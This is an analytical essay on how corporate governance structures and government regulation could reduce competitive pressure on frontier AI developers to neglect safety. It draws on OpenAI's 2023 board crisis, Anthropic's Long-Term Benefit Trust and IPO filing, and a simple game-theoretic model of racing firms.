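# Combining corporate governance and government regulation to reduce pressure on AI developers to neglect safety

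## Why AI developers are pressed to neglect safety, and what boards and laws can each do

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely decide for themselves how much to test a new model before release, and the market rewards them for moving quickly. Corporate governance and government regulation can both counter this pressure. Corporate governance works within the company, through the rules and bodies that determine who controls it, whose interests its directors must serve, and who can remove them. Government regulation can forbid conduct, compel a company to hand over information, or make it pay for harm it causes. Whether the two achieve more together than separately depends on where the pressure comes from and how much of it each can address.

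### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the most familiar source of pressure to neglect safety. A developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis describes an alleged example in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who used ChatGPT, allege that the company refused its safety team's request for more time for red-teaming (adversarial testing) so that it could launch before a competitor.

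Experimental evidence also supports this, though it comes from people playing a simplified game, not from companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind tended more to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Appetite for risk alone did not explain what participants chose.

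Competition does not always push developers to neglect safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products among the things that can reverse this effect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant commented that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash. Another, however, expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable.

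Investors add a second pressure. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, describes it in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). Large funds hold the savings of ordinary people, who want long-term growth and who suffer as taxpayers and consumers when a company shifts its costs onto society. But fund managers have their own reasons to seek short-term profit, and they demand it from company managers, who must deliver returns or face replacement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to list its shares. The filing includes both growth plans and warnings of catastrophic risk. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability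 could outpace safety.

Cloud and chip suppliers put pressure on AI developers through contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity arrives. Six months at that rate would cost more than the $16.3 billion of revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* count of about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Customers pay by use, but many of these costs are fixed, so Anthropic must keep paying them while a delayed model earns nothing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports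 that Anthropic told investors that slow growth could strain its liquidity, and that the big cloud companies sell competing models and could favour them in pricing or access to computing. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so the contracts put more pressure on its decisions over years than on any single launch date.

Staff who hold shares gain when the company's value rises and lose when a board puts that value at risk. More than 700 OpenAI employees revolted when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But Strine credits technology workers with raising the alarm about harmful uses of their companies' products, and he advises boards to protect workers who do so. He adds that if pay depends on sales alone, staff will treat management's talk of ethics as branding.

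### Costs that fall on other people

An externality underlies all four pressures. Economists use the term for harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in it, and that the decision-maker does not pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets users create sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social damage that the product's price does not include. A company has even less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

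Developers also put one another at risk. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to separate the risk that each developer's speed imposes on the others from the contest for market leadership. The paper models three developers advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving early and better odds of winning the commercial prize. In the main calibration,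 a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule on research effort, chosen for the developers' joint profit, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the same delay.

Most of that difference comes from the contest, but Gan acknowledges that his assumptions partly determine the result, since he sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. He also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the contest explains on average less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Under either assumption, neither force alone produces the full race. A well-designed liability rule might make each developer count the whole hazard of its own research, which would lower the modelled probability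 of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent. The common rule lowers it to about 6 percent.

### What a company's own rules can do

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. American courts do not usually second-guess directors' decisions, because the business judgment rule presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they served the company. A plaintiff must first rebut that presumption, for instance by showing a conflict of interest.

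The rule gives directors more room for caution than people often suppose. A board may delay a profitable model if it honestly believes that an accident would hurt the company more than the delay would, though the rule equally protects a decision to launch.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The same article says that PBC status could lead some investors to value its shares less. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people injured by a neglected risk have no claim under it.

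Nonprofit control goes further because a nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors owe their duty to its purpose. If a nonprofit can appoint the directors of a business, people without a claim on the profits can overrule those who have one. Gadinis rates this as strong protection for safety with one large drawback, limited access to capital. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created an arm in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

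### What the law can do from outside

Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report facts, such as its test results, its serious incidents or its safety framework (the written policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides). Securities law already requires much disclosure, but for shareholders' benefit. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

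Licensing forbids a company to sell a product, or sometimes even to develop it, until a regulator has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) designs such a scheme for frontier AI, modelled on American rules for aircraft and drugs. In 1937 a drug manufacturer checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In the AI version, a developer planning a very large training run would first apply for permission. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after passing them all. The main difficulty is writing requirements that cover the real dangers and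 finding experiments that reliably test them. A developer might also use an unapproved model internally, which a rule about sales would not prevent.

In an audit, an outside body checks a company's controls or claims. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes audits ranging from tests run through the ordinary product to full inspection of training data and internal documents.

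Liability makes a company compensate people after harm has occurred. Under a fault rule the victim must show that the company was careless, while strict liability requires only that its product caused the harm. Either way someone has to trace the cause, and with AI the developer of the model, the builder of the application and the business that deployed it may all have contributed. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if no harm has occurred. Brundage prefers federal fines for breaches of specific safety standards, together with some reward for honestly reporting mistakes.

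### A game with two developers

A simple game illustrates how governance and regulation can combine. Its payoffs are invented and are not estimates for real companies. Two developers, Firm A and Firm B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell gives Firm A's profit first, then Firm B's.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A fast** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If developer B is careful, developer A earns 9 by going fast and 6 by taking care. If B goes fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 1 by taking care. A therefore earns 3 more by going fast in either case, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both took care.

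Now let *s* be the value that a firm's governance puts on care, measured in units of profit. Let *F* be the fine for neglect and *p* the chance that a regulator detects it, so that a fast firm expects to pay *pF*. Against a careful rival, care is the better choice when 6 + *s* > 9 − *pF*. Against a fast rival, the condition is 1 + *s* > 4 − *pF*. Both simplify to

*s* + *pF* > 3.

| Situation in both firms | *s* | *F* | *p* | *s* + *pF* | Choice |
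|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance alone | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Fast |
| Fine alone | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Fast |
| Governance and fine | 1.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 | Careful |
| Fine with better internal reporting | 0 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | Careful |

In the third row, governance and the fine are additive complements. Both add to the same incentive and neither is enough alone, but more of one reduces the need for the other. With *p* at 0.2, the fine would have to exceed 15 if the board had no concern for safety, but only 7.5 if the board had *s* = 1.5. A large enough fine alone would also be sufficient, as would a committed enough board in each firm.

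The fourth row shows an enabling complement, where one tool makes another work better. Suppose internal reporting raises the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.35, because an inspector can read the company's records or staff can safely speak to a regulator. With a fine of 10, the expected fine rises from 2 to 3.5, which is enough even if the directors don't care about safety. Better reporting would not have this effect if there were no fine.

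Additive and enabling complements fail in different ways. If investors replace the cautious directors in the third row, *s* drops to zero, the total falls to 2 and the firms go fast. The arrangement in the fourth row still works after a change of directors, but a firm that intends to go fast has a motive to keep its own reporting weak, because weak reporting lowers its expected fine. A legislature would therefore have to require the reporting, protect the people who do it or reward firms for it.

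Finally, suppose that Firm A has *s* = 4, Firm B has *s* = 0 and there is no fine. A takes care whatever B does. B goes fast, because that earns it 9 rather than 6. A's profit is 1, and its investors can see that it would have made 4 by going fast too.

One limitation of the game is that its firms choose only once, whereas real firms watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but the leader pauses out of self-interest when it is high, even without government involvement. At intermediate risk, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a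 firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Disclosure may therefore help even without fines to enforce it, which the one-round game cannot show.

Neglecting safety can also hurt a company without a fine. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated race, designed by Domingos and Han, that lasts nine rounds on average. The unsafe move always earns more in the current round but adds to a private risk that the company carries through the race. A company in that position might act safely to protect itself, or might take the risk because it has fallen behind.

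The payoffs above also include only profits, not harm to people injured in an accident, so the outcome that suits both firms may not be safe enough for the public. And the game treats *s*, *p* and *F* as fixed, but investors can change a board, companies can lobby over the size of a fine, and no regulator can collect a fine larger than what the company owns.

### How far each can reach

A board governs only one company. Gan estimates the effect of one company slowing down alone, though his figures depend on his assumptions. In his model of three developers, when one slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they give to research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry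 may not adopt similar safety measures, and thezvi reads the filing to mean that the company will not slow development unless others do too.

A regulator can bind every company in its territory, but it often knows less than the people it regulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. It also notes that model capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. A rule can go out of date in the meantime. For example, some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it is used.

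Political support for regulation is also uncertain, and the race weakens it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation is hard to apply beyond a country's borders and that critics, including the Trump administration, already argue that it risks losing ground to competitors. A regulator that covers every domestic firm therefore still faces the same problem as a company's board, since safety requirements could put those firms behind foreign competitors it can't easily regulate.

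### Strine and Gadinis

Strine argues from history that companies will not restrain themselves without outside rules. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol, all of which profit-seeking companies sold while others bore the harm. Shareholders are supposed to receive only what is left after a company has met its obligations, but he says they often take out more than they put in, and the company never fully compensates society for the harm. He compares the market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. Firm A, with its high *s*, is in the same position as those players.

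Strine mainly wants to make neglecting safety more expensive. He proposes that companies that use AI should at first be strictly liable for the harm it causes, though they might later earn a defence by proving that the system is safer than human decision-making. If a subsidiary cannot pay, liability should pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches someone who can. He also wants limits on corporate political spending, because companies otherwise use shareholders' money to weaken the rules meant to bind them. Directors, in his view, should see for themselves how the company makes money from AI, and set up a committee for the risks of their particular business instead of leaving everything to the audit committee. But he expects these board measures to work within a framework that the law enforces.

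Gadinis argues that the law that governs companies already governs AI, because companies decide on training, safety testing, release and access. He identifies three mechanisms: the corporate form gives people discretion, directors' duty of oversight makes them pay attention to central risks, and securities law requires candour. None of these determines what a company should decide, so Gadinis looks to "corporate ordering", the rules that companies write for themselves. Microsoft, for example, has an internal review for sensitive uses of AI that has handled more than 900 submissions. Such rules can spread through the industry and then into statute, and he reads the structure of the European Union's AI Act as largely a copy of such internal arrangements.

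This account persuasively explains where regulators get their ideas, and it suggests that good internal practice can ease their shortage of information. It is less persuasive as a reason to rely on company law because, by Gadinis's own description, the three mechanisms leave a company free to choose speed over safety, and a company's leaders decide how strictly its own rules bind it. He gives the example of OpenAI, whose systems flagged a user's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders judged that the case fell short of their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat and closed the account instead. The user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. Seven lawsuits followed, and Canada introduced online-harms legislation that could make such reports mandatory.

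## OpenAI in November 2023: a safety-minded board against staff and investors

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later it reinstated him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The directors owed their legal duty to a charitable mission and investors had no vote over them, so they were formally free to put safety ahead of profit. But they could not sustain their decision against opposition from the company's staff and its largest supplier.

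### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI's parent organization was a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors chose their own successors. Usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

In 2019 the directors moved the operating business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how Microsoft eventually held 49 percent of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion. Staff and venture capital funds also held stakes. Every investor received a notice that it would be wise to see the money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission took precedence over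 profit.

Returns above the 100-fold cap would go to the charity, but the cap did little to make investors patient. Someone who put in $10 million could still receive up to $1 billion, so until the company had grown enormously, investors gained from each rise in its value much as they would in an ordinary company.

The board had six members that November. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

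### The five days

At noon on Friday 17 November the directors, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly promised to work with the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors.

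Senior managers argued with the board over the weekend. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible view of the directors' duty, since the charity they governed existed to make AI safe and beneficial, not to preserve its subsidiary. But it is unlikely to have reassured people whose jobs and shares depended on the subsidiary.

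Murati was soon trying to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and told all OpenAI employees they could have jobs there too.

On 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees said in a signed letter that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned, according to a *New York Times* report from that day cited by Fried and Reiter. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. During the crisis, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's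 dishonesty for a year* (2026).

The board yielded on 22 November and agreed to Altman's return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI named Bret Taylor as chair of the new board and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as its third member. Fortune (2023) reported that a week later the company confirmed Altman's return and said Microsoft would join the board as a non-voting observer. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024.

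### The board's reason, and what remains disputed

The directors wrote in their public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, as DW's *Sam Altman* (2023) reported. They did not accuse him of any particular safety failure.

More evidence emerged in May 2026, when a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which he had earlier said filled a 52-page document. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Newsday. Murati's example directly concerned safety. She testified that Altman once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison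 Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

Altman disputes this account. He spoke in court of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

It is also unclear how far the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter collect press reports that some directors thought Altman was commercialising products too fast, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him. Most of the testimony is about honesty, but honesty and safety are hard to separate for a part-time board, which depends on the chief executive to tell it about the company's risks. OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. If Murati's account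 is accurate, her example involved both a false statement and an attempt to avoid a safety check.

The board's vague public explanation weakened its position. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never received a clear reason for the dismissal, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Staff and investors could see the danger to the company far more easily than what the directors were trying to prevent.

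### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of why companies with many small shareholders abandon social commitments, a process they call "amoral drift". They assume that shareholders care about the harm a company does only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

In a hypothetical example, a bidder offers a shareholder $10 more than her share is worth and plans to raise profits by polluting. She would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But her share has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing is worth 10 cents to her and she sells. If the others reason the same way, the bidder wins even though every shareholder might have preferred a clean company. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the polluting strategy before a bidder can. Many directors also believe that the law obliges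 them to maximise shareholder value, so they may adopt such strategies even without a bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist pressure from shareholders by taking power away from them, for example through a charter that requires clean conduct, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had that kind of board and did not have many small shareholders who could sell to a bidder, but the board still lost to staff and investors.

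*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* revises the theory to account for this. It attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", people and companies that own a large stake in future profits and also supply something the company cannot replace. OpenAI's engineers could leave, and other developers were eager to hire them. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Ordinary investors cannot make a comparable threat. The chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders while giving equity to groups with far more leverage.

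Young companies pay in equity because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Equity makes employees more willing to take risks, because their shares can make them rich if a gamble succeeds. An employee on a salary alone prefers caution, since she gains little if the gamble succeeds and loses her job if it fails. Directly after Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of OpenAI employees' shares and considering valuing the shares at zero. In February 2024, staff sold shares to Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

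This account, which the chapter presents as partly speculative, explains the staff's power better than it explains their motives. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter although they distrusted Altman. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati said in June 2026 that it would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. Toner, however, testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Employees worried about their shares and employees worried about OpenAI's survival both had reason to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which concern mattered more.

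### Changing how staff are paid

If equity turns staff against a cautious board, a company could tie the equity to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which give employees more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the company has met its targets. Here the targets would be meeting safety goals and avoiding accidents.

Making employees wait three years for their shares does less to discourage harms that take longer to appear. In an invented example, an employee's shares will be worth 100 if the company develops a model carefully and 130 if it rushes. Rushing carries a 40 percent chance of a serious failure, and she loses all the shares if the failure comes to light before she receives them. If three-quarters of failures come to light in time, rushing gives her a 30 percent chance of losing everything and an expected payment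 of 91, so she prefers care. If only a quarter do, the chance of loss is 10 percent and the expected payment is 117, so she prefers to rush. Such pay therefore suits harms that people notice quickly, like biased outputs, better than dangers that may take a decade to emerge. With a longer wait, more failures would come to light in time, but the job would be less attractive than one at a competitor.

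Someone also has to measure safety, and whoever does controls a large part of everyone's pay. A board committed to the mission might measure it fairly, but a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets. The chapter therefore recommends an outside evaluator rather than the board.

Special kinds of debt could reduce the need for equity. A company would borrow from lenders who care about its mission and use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", the company does not have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. If a company has 100 shares and the debt would convert into another 25, the existing owners' stake would fall from 100 to 80 percent. Ignoring the debt the company would no longer owe, the owners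 would gain from abandoning the mission only if doing so raised the company's value by more than 25 percent.

The chapter's main objection to this debt is that too few people would buy it. Private companies cannot raise money from the general public, and OpenAI has argued that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of its work. The measurement problem also applies, because someone must decide when a company has abandoned its mission. In November 2023 the directors thought Altman's leadership endangered the mission, while most of the staff thought firing him did. A contract that made billions of dollars depend on who was right would have given both sides more reason to fight.

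Staff on salaries might not have supported the board either. They want a stable employer, and the dismissal threatened to destroy theirs. Pay linked to safety might make them more careful about releasing a model, but it gives them no clear reason to accept a sudden change of chief executive.

### When guardians do too much

Scholars who doubt mission-bound boards usually fear that such boards will give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter see the opposite danger in "mission guardians", their term for self-appointed people who can override investors to serve a company's social mission. Because nobody can replace these guardians and nothing rewards them for succeeding, they may hurt both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and found one earlier example, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

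When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave a board in place to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of its eleven seats belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

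In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because it objected to sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, though it also reported disappointing results around then. The decision also led to a lawsuit, which Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business, including in the territories where the board had wanted sales to end.

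Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The attempt to remove Altman nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and it ended with Altman in charge and most of the directors gone. Several of the more safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have occurred if investors had appointed the directors.

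That is probably true, but directors whom investors appoint would also be less likely to sacrifice profit for safety, which is what guardians were meant to do. The evidence is also thin. It comes from two companies, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Researchers might have left OpenAI over safety even if the board had never acted. Guardians have also proved easier to remove than their formal powers suggest. When Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned. The former directors are challenging this in court.

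In both companies, the directors could make a dramatic decision but could not control how others responded. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. "Too much" and "too little" may therefore describe the same weakness. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. They note that Anthropic's investors can dismiss its trustees, and argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring leaves its guardians largely as powerful as before.

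### Protecting safety staff inside the company

OpenAI's directors had one powerful tool, dismissing the chief executive, but poor information about when to use it. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Caputo (2024) proposes a remedy that draws on agencies American law protects from presidential control. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for instance, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it holds.

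OpenAI's safety staff had no such protection when Caputo wrote. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and membership changed every year. The board was supposed to oversee the chief executive, but it relied on his appointees to pass on warnings and might never learn how serious a warning was if they dismissed it.

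Caputo would require the board to approve these appointments, protect the members from dismissal, and fund their work with money that did not depend on the company's growth. These changes would slow some decisions, which he accepts as a drawback of any regulation. If they had existed in 2023, staff with doubts about a safety review could have taken them to the board without fearing for their jobs, and the board might have had specific evidence to show Microsoft and the employees. But while Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law, a company can repeal its own, so the new directors who arrived in November 2023 could have removed them. Caputo concludes that companies would still need outside regulation.

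### What regulation could have changed

Toner and McCauley drew a similar conclusion from their defeat. In a May 2024 article in *The Economist*, which TIME quotes, they praised sincere private efforts to develop AI responsibly but argued that self-regulation becomes unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives" and that governments must play an active part. They were defending their own decision, but the events support them in that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and still could not make the dismissal last.

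The directors already had authority over the company and a strict duty to its mission, so a law strengthening either would have changed little. The threat of a fine for releasing unsafe models would have reduced the profit that staff and Microsoft could expect from releasing models quickly, and it would have remained after the cautious directors left. But it would probably have made no difference during the five days, since the board had not accused the company of an unlawful release.

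Mandatory reporting to a regulator, with legal protection for staff who raise concerns, would have addressed the board's lack of evidence. Microsoft would have found it much harder to dismiss a regulator's finding that OpenAI had tried to avoid a safety review than the board's statement about candour. Such a finding might not have persuaded the staff, though. Murati worked for Altman's return even though she knew about the incident she later described in court.

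The staff's threat to resign depended on Microsoft's promise of jobs. If competition law had treated hiring almost all of a company's staff as a merger, a regulator could have delayed the move and given the board time to explain itself. Such a rule would need to be narrow, because employees who leave a company over safety also need to be able to find work elsewhere.

Licensing would have changed the board's choices most. If every developer had needed approval before releasing a powerful model, Altman's team would have faced the same tests at Microsoft as at OpenAI. A director worried about a particular model could have taken the evidence to the regulator, which could have stopped the release without the board having to remove anyone. But the directors said they could not trust what Altman told them, and a regulator's decision about a model would not have settled whether he should run the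 company.

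## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a mission structure among competitors

In June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic adopted a structure that divides the power OpenAI had given to a single board. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but does not run the company, and a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust. Anthropic has so far avoided a public crisis like OpenAI's, but competition has tested its commitments more gradually, because caution puts it at a disadvantage whenever other developers are less careful.

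### How the Trust works

As a PBC, Anthropic must balance its mission against profit, but shareholders in an ordinary PBC still elect the directors and can replace any who give the mission too much weight. The Trust takes part of that power from them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve a stated aim rather than particular people, as most trusts do. The aim mirrors the company's own, so the trustees must also consider profit and the people the company affects. They hold special Class T stock, which lets them elect directors.

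At first, the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. They would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or once it had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised money much faster than that, including $30 billion in one round in February 2026, so the trustees gained the right to elect a majority early. According to Fried and Reiter, the board later grew to seven seats, with the Trust entitled to elect four.

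Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Serving trustees now choose new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. By January 2026, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah was the only original trustee left. He served with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety group Alignment Research Center. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

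The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold customers' confidential data or refuse requests that would take clearly excessive effort. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can enforce the Trust against them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues name nobody who could enforce it on behalf of the public, and stockholders are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

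### The removal clause

Trustees and stockholders can amend the arrangement together, but a supermajority of stockholders can also amend it without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" because it would presumably let investors dismiss the trustees and the directors those trustees elected. The required majority rises over time because, Morley and colleagues explain, the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology grows more powerful. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, they could read Anthropic's charter, but the company had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority.

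Fried and Reiter favour the clause because they expect it to deter trustees from a confrontation like the one that nearly destroyed OpenAI. They also doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really at risk, if only for fear of public criticism or government intervention. But this assumes that investors would recognise the risk. OpenAI's directors and staff disagreed in 2023 about what was endangering the mission, and Anthropic's investors might remove the trustees because they sincerely believed the trustees were exaggerating. Fried and Reiter accept that the clause makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

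Other terms limited the Trust before the listing. Some board decisions needed the support of either a particular investor-chosen director or 61 percent of the board, and four of the seven directors made up only 57 percent. An unpublished agreement with investors specified these decisions. The Trust could not veto a merger, although it had a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

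### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft share-listing document to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published a full version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, which valued it at about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

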